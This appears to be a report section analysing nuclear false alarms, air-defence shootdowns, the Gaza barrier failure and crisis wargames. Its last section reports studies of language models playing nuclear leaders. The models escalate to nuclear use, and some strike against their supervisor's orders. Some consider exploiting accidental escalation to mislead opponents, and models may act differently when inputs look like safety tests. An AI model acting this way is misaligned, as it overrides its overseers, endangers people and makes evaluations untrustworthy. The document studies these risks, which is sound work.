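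The East German *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) describes how the KGB chose its indicators of a surprise attack. General Shapkin of the KGB said that about a third of NATO's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so NATO might be able to attack without most of the expected preparations. The KGB therefore tried to list only the steps an attacker could not skip.

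Officers abroad had much broader instructions. They were to monitor the president's flying command post, the flow of money and gold on Wall Street, and the movement of expensive jewellery and rare paintings. All of these can change for harmless reasons.

From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. In London, none of the political officers working on RYAN believed that an attack was close, and two complained to their chief. The station still sent alarming reports to satisfy Moscow.

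This can make headquarters greatly overestimate the risk of an attack. Suppose a station sends an alarming report 95% of the time when an attack is coming and 90% of the time when none is. Each report should then raise the odds of an attack by only about 6%. But if headquarters believes the station sends such reports only 10% of the time when no attack is coming, it will multiply the odds by 9.5.

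People made most of RYAN's judgements, despite its reputation as a computer that predicted war. In August 1984 the KGB was still planning the equipment to transmit and evaluate reports in real time, and it was setting up a unit of about 15 people to watch the indicators around the clock. Shapkin warned that badly planned computer projects might never be put into practice. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) treats this remark as East German mockery of Soviet computing, but Wolf's note records it as Shapkin's own advice, drawn from Soviet experience.

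Much of the early information about RYAN came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Unredacted (2014) points out that some of the translated documents lack Russian originals to confirm them, although KGB annual reports and files from other Eastern bloc countries support his account. The model's scores are harder to check because censors removed details of the sources from the American review.

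### Able Archer

Every autumn, NATO headquarters staff practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. In February 1983 the KGB told its stations that NATO's "nuclear consultations" were probably a stage of immediate preparation for an attack, and that missiles might follow 7 to 10 days after a preliminary decision. The exercise was therefore bound to produce one of the signs that KGB officers were watching for under RYAN.

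The exercise of 2–11 November 1983 also differed from earlier ones. NATO used new message formats and sent messages moving imaginary forces through every stage of alert. Some American crews taxied aircraft out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Shortly before the exercise, American bases had tightened security because of a bombing in Beirut, and coded messages between Washington and London had increased because of the American invasion of Grenada. A Soviet analyst could easily have read both changes as preparations for war.

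Warsaw Pact air forces stopped almost all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November 1983. Jones and colleagues report, citing the review, that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them. One Soviet air army's alert included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", according to a 1989 memo by Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, published by the National Security Archive. Perroots, who was head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe in 1983, decided against raising the American alert level in response. The board concluded that the officers in charge had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

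In 1984 American intelligence agencies had judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The board disagreed. It thought the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger" without meaning to.

War on the Rocks argues that evidence from the Eastern bloc must decide whether the Able Archer exercise nearly got out of control, and that the bloc's archives and senior officials do not support that claim. The Politburo records that historians have seen don't mention the exercise. Marshal Akhromeyev, a senior Soviet commander, could not remember it in a later interview, though he recalled the larger series of exercises it belonged to as dangerous. Those who take the scare more seriously reply that some records are still secret and that Andropov may have discussed the matter from his hospital bed. They can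 also point to a 1995 study for the US government, which found that American analysts had underestimated Soviet fears of a first strike (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). That finding supports a general fear more than a panic over one exercise.

There is good evidence that Soviet air units took unusual precautions, but little that leaders in Moscow came close to ordering an attack. The risk may have depended mostly on the American response. Two senior CIA officials who answered Perroots's memo called the episode "worrisome" and accepted that another officer in his position might have recommended a precautionary alert, with serious consequences. Software that automatically matched a rival's alert level would have raised the American alert level, which Perroots avoided doing. The State Department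 has since removed 15 pages on the episode, including his memo, from its official history.

The board also criticised the method behind the 1984 assessments. Analysts could reasonably have thought that Soviet alarm was probably propaganda, but they should have asked what would happen if they were wrong. If the fear was real, provocative exercises could increase the risk of war. Mistaking propaganda for real fear would have done much less harm.

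### Perimetr and the argument for waiting

Soviet leaders had reason to fear a sudden strike because only they could release the launch codes. If an attack had killed them first, the missiles might have stayed in their silos. The Soviets calculated that the Pershing II missile could reach Moscow about eight minutes after they detected it, though its actual range was too short.

Perimetr, the semi-automatic retaliation system that the Soviet Union deployed in 1985, reduced the pressure to fire before those minutes ran out. Let q be the chance that an alarm is true, R the loss from failing to retaliate against a real attack, and W the loss from starting a war by mistake. A leader who cares only about average losses launches if

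q × R > (1 − q) × W

With invented figures of R = 50 and W = 100, the leader launches when q is above 67%. If Perimetr makes retaliation almost certain and cuts R to 5, the leader launches only when q is above 95%. Perimetr can therefore make a launch on a false alarm less likely even if the alarm is just as uncertain, whereas better sensors help by reducing that uncertainty.

The argument works only if the leader trusts Perimetr enough to wait. The Soviet Union did not rely on Perimetr alone. According to Podvig's history, the country kept adding warning satellites after 1985, and the network reached full strength in December 1987, with nine satellites in elongated orbits and one in a fixed position. An American intelligence report published by the National Security Archive also describes launch on warning as part of Soviet doctrine. Perimetr may still have made leaders more patient, but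 no public record shows a leader holding back because of it.

Perimetr also moved some of the danger to a later stage. If a single nuclear weapon had exploded on Soviet soil, by accident or in a limited attack, while another fault cut the link to Moscow, a surviving leader might have investigated or retaliated on a small scale. The officers in Perimetr's bunker would have had much less information, and the system's purpose was to launch the whole force. With better sensors, they could have confirmed a nuclear explosion more reliably, but they still would not have known why it happened or what their leaders would have wanted.

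Perimetr could not deter an American strike on the Soviet leaders because Moscow kept it secret. Most public knowledge of the system comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and designers, some of whom had reason to defend their work.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. They saw an object rising from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines might patrol, and reported a possible missile.

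Petrov's reasoning that a real attack would involve more than a few missiles would have been less reassuring this time. A single missile could have begun a larger attack if its warhead exploded high above Russia and blinded the radars. But Russia's satellites were near full strength and could watch the American missile fields for a larger launch. Within minutes, officers established that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

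President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president with military commanders, for the first time. His statement is the main evidence that the alarm reached him, but it is imperfect evidence because he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had a reason to remind people of Russia's strength. Podvig's history confirms only that the warning system detected the rocket.

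The satellite network soon deteriorated. For part of 1999, no satellite could detect American launches for almost five hours a day, and in 2001 a fire at the control station cut contact with all four remaining satellites. Many people feared that such a poor system would cause an accidental war, but Podvig argued that Russian officers were very unlikely to launch missiles on its evidence because they knew how bad it was.

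That argument is persuasive as long as commanders know about the faults. Repairing a warning system can therefore be dangerous, because leaders may again trust it enough to launch on warning. Russia has since begun to modernise its early warning and nuclear command systems, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*.

### Which failures better AI could prevent

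Perimetr has no publicly known false alarm, so the comparison covers the other cases.

| Case | Sensing | Interpretation | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oko, 1983 | Software mistook sunlight for missiles | Petrov judged correctly | He reported that the alarm was false |
| RYAN, from 1981 | Officers collected signs with many harmless causes | Headquarters assumed that an attack was likely | Reports left out the officers' doubts |
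| Able Archer, 1983 | Both sides detected real activity | Some Soviet units may have suspected an attack, and American analysts dismissed the fear | American commanders had no guidance about Soviet fears |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Radar detected a real rocket | Crews thought it might be a missile | Norway's notice did not reach them |

AI would have helped most with Oko. Software trained on reflected sunlight could learn to reject it. But in 1983 the network had been at operational strength for only one previous September, so the training data might not have included the same combination of sun, cloud and satellite position. A different kind of sensor would have been a more reliable remedy. In 1979 the Soviet Union had ordered satellites that could detect missiles against the Earth's surface, but it did not launch the first until 1991.

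Simple software would have been enough to give the crew a likely explanation for the Norwegian alarm at once, by comparing each new radar track with a shared list of expected launches. AI could read launch notices in several languages and add them to the list, but only if the foreign ministry passed them on.

RYAN would have been much harder to fix. A language model could have combined the London station's reports into a clear and convincing summary without detecting that the officers had written them to please Moscow. It would have been better used to look for harmless explanations, such as the link between the coded messages to London and the invasion of Grenada. The KGB's analysts could have done that themselves, but their orders were to find evidence of an attack.

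## Accidents and missed attacks in automated air defence and border surveillance

The false alarms in American and Soviet nuclear warning systems provide little evidence of what happens when people act on one, because nobody launched a missile in response. Air-defence crews have acted on false alarms several times. They may have less than a minute to decide, and few people are involved in the decision to fire. Investigators have studied in detail four cases in which crews shot down aircraft after a false alarm, along with an attack that a sensor-equipped border barrier failed to stop.

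### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar and computers that tracks many targets at once and guides missiles to them. Aegis recorded its radar data and every button its operators pressed, so the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could compare what the system displayed with what the crew reported.

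The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. It climbed steadily inside its air corridor towards Dubai, and its transponder, a radio that answers radar queries with an identifying code, sent a civilian one. Aegis recorded all of this correctly, but the ship's crew told Captain Rogers that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

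The F-14 label came from a single military code that the crew associated with Iranian fighters. An operator had set the equipment to receive replies from around the airport and needed to move that setting by hand as the airliner flew away, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner remained labelled as an F-14 even though the code never appeared again.

A petty officer then reported several times that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress rejects data that do not fit their expectations. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the reports on without checking the altitude on his own console. Rogers was watching large screens that could not show altitude in real time.

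Aegis may have added to the confusion. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the computer replaced the airliner's track number, 4474, with one that another ship, USS Sides, was using for the same plane. It then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was still unidentified, approaching and ignoring warnings. General Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The captain of Sides, whose judgement gives some support to Crist's view, saw that the aircraft was climbing and not emitting a fighter's radar signals, and concluded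 that it was an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture.

Rogers was under more pressure because his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats with one of its guns jammed, and he had less than a minute for the final decision. American commanders had warned him that Iran might attack over the holiday weekend and had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. This made an attack seem more likely, but harmless aircraft were still far more common than attackers. Oman's air traffic controllers handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July, while Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986.

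An earlier missed attack had made the US Navy more willing to fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait to be attacked before firing. Such a change risks more false alarms, as lowering an alarm threshold does.

After the inquiry, the Pentagon planned to change the Aegis displays and to give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

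### Patriot batteries in Iraq

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, they deployed about 60 Patriot batteries to shoot down ballistic missiles. In March and April, Patriots also shot down one American and one British fighter jet, killing three crew members (Fox News, *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*).

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Aegis had left people to identify aircraft, but the Patriot's software did this itself. The battery's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The board thought this design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while allied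 aircraft flew some 41,000 missions.

When few of the aircraft and missiles a system observes are hostile, even rare errors can make up a large share of its engagements. The board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even with only a million observations, two shootdowns would amount to one fatal error in 500,000. Yet two of the 11 targets in the engagements the board describes were friendly.

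Other safeguards had failed too. Allied aircraft were supposed to identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal, but this system performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed the problem, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The batteries were also poorly connected to other radars that might have contradicted the software. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile system.

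The board recommended giving crews more control over major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. That would help only if the crews also had better information. An operator who sees a track labelled "missile", receives no friendly signal and cannot consult another radar has little basis for overruling the label. Repairing the identification system and the data links may matter as much as adding human approval. The board acknowledged that it often lacked the data to establish exact causes, so it is unclear whether a more cautious crew would have saved either aircraft.

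### Ukraine International flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and it expected the United States to strike back. World of Aviation reports that Iran raised its air-defence alert at about 4 a.m. and required military approval for departing flights. At 6:10 the military cleared Ukraine International flight 752 to leave Tehran. Minutes later, an Iranian air-defence unit shot it down with two missiles, killing all 176 people on board.

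Janes identifies the weapon as a Tor-M1, a mobile missile launcher with its own radar, operated by Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The crew had moved it without realigning it to north, so every direction it displayed was wrong by 107 degrees. According to Iran's *Factual Report- PS752 Accident investigation* (2020), the operator saw a target to the west-south-west (250°) flying north-east (52°). Subtracting the error puts the aircraft to the south-east (143°), flying north-west (305°). An airliner leaving the airport therefore seemed to be approaching from the west-south-west. Iran later admitted it had mistaken the airliner for an American missile, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020).

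Iran's investigators concluded that the operator could not get a message through to the air-defence coordination centre and then fired without the required approval. He fired within a minute of detecting the target, and a Revolutionary Guards general said he had only ten seconds to decide. AIN's *Iran says air defense system failings caused PS752 shootdown* (2020) notes that the coordination centre had cleared the flight, so a single working call could have identified the airliner.

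Canada, which lost many citizens in the shootdown, asked its own Forensic Team to review the evidence. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the team argued that the misalignment should have been obvious to the unit's commanders, because it would have shifted every target by the same angle and the unit had probably consulted them about earlier departures that morning. The team's chapter *Command and Control Failures* adds that a joint civilian and military centre had data on the flight, but Iran has not shown that these data reached the missile unit.

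Iran's final report, issued in March 2021, concentrated on the operator and left out the actions of other military personnel. Iran had an interest in blaming one person, and Canada was trying to hold the Iranian state responsible. The account of the misalignment depends largely on Iranian evidence, and the final report gives the error as 105 degrees instead of 107. The Canadian team's criticism is persuasive even if the Iranian account is true, because an air-defence network should not depend on one crew remembering to realign its radar.

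Ordinary software could have caught this error by comparing the radar's tracks with the known positions of airliners. A constant difference in direction would have revealed the misalignment before anyone had to make a decision. Closing the airspace would have protected the airliner even with the radar misaligned. The Forensic Team concluded that Iran's management of its airspace fell short of international standards.

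### The Gaza barrier

Israel missed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 despite having completed a barrier about 65 km long around Gaza in December 2021. Israel National News' *Israel-Gaza border barrier completed* lists an underground wall with sensors, a fence more than six metres high, a barrier at sea, radars, cameras and control rooms. According to Kraft's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*, the system also included remote-controlled weapons and cost $1.1 billion. The sensors were meant to detect people approaching or digging. Soldiers in the control rooms could watch the cameras, operate the guns and send troops, so people made the main decisions, unlike in a Patriot battery running automatically.

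Hamas and its allies began the October 7 attack by striking the surveillance systems, and they broke through the fence under cover of heavy rocket fire. The Israeli military counted about 5,500 attackers and 114 breaches, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

Lookouts at the Nahal Oz base still detected the assault almost at once. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* summarises a military inquiry that reconstructed the morning from radio traffic and video. Rocket fire began at 6:29. A lookout reported the first group of attackers at 6:31, before they had crossed the fence, and two others reported breaches at 6:33 and 6:38. But the base had only 162 soldiers, about half the weekday number, and a single sentry guarding it. Fifty-three soldiers died there, including 16 lookouts.

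The troops had also prepared for a much smaller threat. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *IDF probe* that troops at the nearby Paga outpost, where 18 soldiers died, had trained for disturbances at the fence but never for a large assault. The military had likewise designed the barrier to control mass protests and small infiltrations, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025).

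### The warnings that Israel discounted

Israeli intelligence had known of a Hamas invasion plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", since 2018 and obtained a detailed version in May 2022. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings* reports that most senior officers saw it as a long-term ambition. Only two or three fairly junior intelligence analysts, including one known as "V.", insisted that Hamas could carry it out, and some of them repeated the warning in the weeks before the October 2023 attack. Herzi Halevi, who became head of the military in January 2023, says he first heard of the plan after the war began.

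Military planners had assumed that even a surprise attack would involve six to eight crossing points and several dozen attackers. In September 2023, teams ordered to challenge such assumptions largely agreed with the prevailing view that Hamas did not want a war. Such teams add little if they start from the same reports and beliefs as the planners.

Lookouts on the border had also seen signs of Hamas's preparations well before the attack, as a committee under the retired general Sami Turgeman acknowledged in November 2025. The committee, which reviewed 25 of the military's own inquiries, concluded that the military had enough good information to raise an alert, Israel National News reports. In October 2026 the military gave the analyst V. a certificate of appreciation, and its chief praised V.'s "intellectual courage", according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger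 military* (2026).

### What the Israeli inquiries concluded about technology

The Israeli military's 2025 inquiry into its assumptions found that officers had trusted the fence too much and so had stationed fewer troops on the border. It concluded that a barrier needs surveillance, firepower and people, and loses most of its value if any of the three is missing, according to The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel*. The barrier could therefore make Israel less safe even while its sensors worked, because officers who trusted it left fewer soldiers there to respond.

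Kraft reports that the army and Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, also blamed an intelligence system that favoured technology over people. According to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), Roni Numa, a retired general who leads the inquiry into Jericho Wall, has criticised the replacement of Arabic experts with speech-to-text software. Such software can process far more conversations than people, but a transcript leaves out tone and may not convey the meaning of an unusual phrase.

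Dependence on technology was probably a secondary cause. Turgeman's committee did not list it among the six causes it found, which included a false picture of Hamas, neglect of Jericho Wall and poor decisions on the night before the attack. With the same sensors and a more accurate view of Hamas, the military might have kept more troops at the fence.

The evidence is also incomplete. According to Ynet, the committee gave the inquiry into the military's assumptions about Hamas a middling grade and failed five other inquiries, including the one into the night before the attack. Ynet's *Between accountability and absurdity* says that only a small part of the committee's own findings is public. In October 2026 a former investigator complained that Numa's committee had published nothing in ten months, according to the Israeli news site Srugim.

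### Machines, operators and organisations

| Case | Machine | Operators | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Measured height and course correctly but reused a track number | Reported a descent that the console contradicted | Used large screens that could not show altitude |
| Patriots, 2003 | Classified two aircraft as missiles | Had little information with which to overrule the software | Trained crews to trust it and left known identification faults unrepaired |
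| Flight 752 | Displayed directions from a wrong setting | Did not realign the radar, and fired without approval | Kept the airspace open and did not catch the misalignment |
| Gaza barrier | Lost some of its sensors to the attackers | Lookouts reported the breaches promptly | Discounted warnings and stationed too few troops |

Only the Patriot clearly misclassified what it had detected, and less automation might have saved the two fighters in Iraq. Aegis measured the airliner's height correctly. A program that compared the crew's reports with the Aegis data could have warned Rogers that the aircraft was climbing, so more automation might have saved flight 655.

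A radar can measure an object's height directly, but identifying the object as a missile or a friendly aircraft requires interpreting its speed, course and other signs. AI surveillance automates more of this interpretation, so the Patriot is a better guide to its risks than Aegis. Experiments on automation bias can test how readily people accept such interpretations, which the accident inquiries could not do.

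The organisations' errors came earlier and lasted longer than the operators'. Rogers had minutes to decide, and the Iranian operator had less than one minute. But the US military had known about its poor identification system since before the war in Iraq, and Israel had five years to study Jericho Wall. In Sinai, by contrast, someone could usually go and check an alarm, and the sensors did not control any weapons.

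### Interceptions and attacks prevented

Investigators study disasters more closely than routine successes, so these cases cannot show how often such systems fail. The best evidence of success comes from 2003, when Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

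Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information was less impressed. In *Patriots hold your applause* (2003), she pointed out that these missiles were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds Iraq fired in 1991, and that the Patriots could not handle low-flying cruise missiles. The board also called the ballistic missiles relatively slow, but thought their short range made them fairly demanding targets.

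Early claims of success can be badly wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army announced that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds. It later lowered its estimate to 79% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel, according to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003). Congress's auditors put the success rate at 9%, and the Israeli military put it at 2%. The argument continued for years, and *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed both the Army's studies and a rival analysis by two MIT scientists.

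In the 1991 war, a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia after a timing error in a Patriot's software made the system search for the missile in the wrong place. The Patriots' nine interceptions in 2003 may therefore have saved many more people than the three aircrew they killed, though nobody knows where the missiles would have landed. Better identification could have saved the aircrew and still allowed the interceptions.

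The Navy had successes in the Persian Gulf too. In April 1988, USS Wainwright fired on and damaged an Iranian fighter that kept approaching despite repeated warnings. The day before the Vincennes shootdown, USS Halsey warned away a potentially threatening F-14 without firing. But even a warning could endanger an airliner. On 8 June, USS Halyburton ordered a British Airways flight landing at Dubai to turn, which nearly caused a collision with another civilian aircraft.

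The Gaza barrier partly achieved its purpose. According to Ynet, the defences above and below ground forced Hamas to find ways of invading that did not depend on tunnels. The barrier may have prevented some tunnel attacks, though nobody can know how many. Israeli commanders took the decline of the tunnel threat as a sign that the border was secure, while Hamas prepared to cross it above ground.

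## Crisis games and experiments on human judgement

In crisis games and experiments, researchers invent a crisis, change one detail, such as whether advice comes from a person or a program, and compare how people respond. This approximates rerunning an accident with a different machine, which investigators cannot do when they reconstruct what a crew did.

### What officials were willing to use

In 2019 Hersman and colleagues ran eight exercises with nearly 150 people, including former senior officials, nuclear researchers and military operators. In one scenario, China demanded that Taiwan withdraw its navy from the Taiwan Strait, while American ships lost satellite navigation and several American satellites stopped sending images. In the other, North Korea took 50 South Korean marines hostage and sent troops across the border. A technical team proposed ways to gather more information. A policy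 team, playing officials who advise the president, approved or rejected each proposal.

| Proposal | Approved, Taiwan crisis | Approved, Korean crisis |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool for analysing data | 5 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Spying through unknown software flaws | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| Aerial drones | 15 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| Uncrewed ships | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| Small sensors placed on land | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

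The policy teams probably found the AI tool easier to accept because analysing data does not require crossing a border. They approved drones only with limits on where they could fly, which usually kept them out of the rival's airspace. However, there were few votes. If the AI tool had the same 62% chance of approval as the drones, it would still win at least eight of nine votes about 9% of the time.

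Some policy teams also set conditions on the AI tool. Its operators had to have high confidence in it already, someone had to test it before the crisis, and allies would receive its results but not its methods. The first two conditions are hard to meet because nobody can test the program on a real attack. The third would require allies to trust a conclusion they could not check.

The policy teams were much more cautious than the technical teams, who sometimes called the policy teams' decisions "irrational". Technical teams generally expected the equipment to work as intended, while policy teams assumed that it might fail. Policy teams also asked what a risky sensor would reveal that a safer one would not, and often got no clear answer.

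The players' caution depended on where the sensor would operate. In the Taiwan crisis, they approved fixed nets of underwater drones at narrow sea passages all four times. They approved roaming underwater drones only a third of the time, although these would have supplied more useful information. They worried most about aircraft, because the public could see pictures of a drone that had been shot down and demand a response, whereas a government could deny losing one at sea.

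The teams also tended to reject spying on a rival's command networks, even when they badly needed to know what its leaders were deciding. Nobody could suggest a way to spy on conventional command networks without also appearing to threaten nuclear ones. The teams were less cautious in the Korean crisis, where one participant said it would be "deeply irresponsible" not to learn as much as possible about North Korea's nuclear forces. This is worrying because North Korea has more reason than China to find such surveillance threatening.

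Other games have produced much less caution. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a series in which military officers, government officials and academics faced a crisis. Some could launch a cyberattack on the rival's nuclear command network, and many did. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this option also launched a nuclear attack. The ability to disable a network, rather than just watch it, may explain part of the difference.

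Hersman and colleagues did not design their exercises to produce replicable data, and one real event clearly affected the discussion. After Iran shot down the Global Hawk drone in June 2019, the next group worried that China would find drones too easy a target. The group wanted to show resolve by first sending crewed, non-stealth aircraft into the disputed area.

### Losing a drone instead of a pilot

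That group assumed a rival would hesitate to kill a pilot. But if the rival fired anyway, the pilot's death could make retaliation more likely. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He had national security professionals play through similar crises in which the aircraft was either crewed or uncrewed. Those who lost a drone responded with more restraint than those who lost a crewed aircraft.

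This supports using drones for surveillance, but only if they do not cause many more clashes. In an invented example, crewed patrols lead to one shootdown a year, with a 10% chance of escalation. If drone patrols led to three shootdowns a year, each with a 2% chance of escalation, the yearly risk would fall to about 6%. With six shootdowns, it would rise to about 11%. A game that begins with the loss of an aircraft can help estimate the chance of escalation, but it cannot show how many more aircraft governments would send or shoot down.

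Restraint after a loss could also leave a government with less information. A rival that expects no retaliation can shoot down one drone after another until none are watching the border. The government then has to go without that surveillance or send something whose loss would matter more.

### Language models as national leaders

Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, play the military or foreign-policy leaders of different countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all five models escalated early in the game, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, and better reasoning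 did not prevent it. Some models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave the models a longer and more complicated crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

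Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. The table gives the share of those appearances in which the model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
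| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use against forces in battle, and strategic ones against the enemy's homeland. Across all three models, about three-quarters of appearances reached the tactical level. All-out war was much rarer, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one. The actions it had chosen before the rule applied were already extreme, a final nuclear warning in one case and a broad nuclear campaign in the other.

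No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Nuclear threats did little to make opponents back down. After an action at the nuclear level, the opponent reduced its aggression only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a developer who tested such a model only in crises without deadlines could get a misleadingly reassuring result. In a missile attack, leaders would need any advice within minutes.

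These rates probably exaggerate how often the models would recommend nuclear use to a real government. In some scenarios, a player was told that its opportunity might not come again, and every game produced a winner. Both features may have encouraged the models to treat losing as worse than a nuclear war. The samples are also small, and one deliberate all-out war in Gemini's 14 appearances is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 34%.

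Payne had no people play the same game, so the results cannot show that the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a scenario about a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, they found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was written.

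Wording also affects how newer models behave. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, through a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the instructions emphasised coercion, and much less when they emphasised norms. Escalation meant steps such as economic pressure or leaving an alliance, not nuclear attack. Payne ran all his games in English, so *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether the language of the prompt matters.

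A test can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports this effect for judgements about war. If a model is more restrained when its input looks like a safety test, a good score may not predict its advice in a crisis. The same problem limits what governments can learn from standard sets of questions such as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which covers escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

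### From playing a leader to watching a rival

A model playing a leader in a crisis game receives a clear description of what its opponent did and chooses a response, whereas a surveillance program has to work out what happened from unclear data. How reckless or cautious a model is in the game may not indicate how well it can distinguish sunlight from a rocket motor. These games are therefore weak evidence about systems used only for surveillance. They are more relevant to systems that recommend responses, or whose written summaries make some responses seem more natural than others.

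The forecasts in Payne's games come closer to surveillance, and they were often accurate. On a scale where all-out nuclear war scored 1,000, Claude's forecasts in games without a deadline missed by 85 points on average. But the models relied heavily on the opponent's past behaviour, and their forecasts failed when that behaviour changed. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On the last turn, Gemini forecast a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign.

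In another game, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that the opponent's repeated bluffs were hiding preparations for a real strike. It still forecast only another threat, and the opponent struck. Gemini gave too little weight to the correct possibility, much as Israeli officers did with the Hamas invasion plan. An AI report that mentions a possible attack is of little use to leaders if its main estimate is that none will come.

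The rule that produced accidents affected 18 of the 21 games. Only the player whose action had changed knew that the escalation was unintended, because the opponent saw just the action. Some models considered how to benefit from the accident, for instance by letting the opponent believe that they were willing to take wild risks. Better sensors would have shown the opponent the act more clearly without revealing that it was a mistake.

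### How readily people accept a machine's advice

In the warning systems that governments have described publicly, a human officer reviews a program's warning before any response. The officer's value depends on avoiding both automation bias and the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have good reason to trust it. In a warning centre, algorithm aversion could lead an officer to dismiss a correct warning of an attack.

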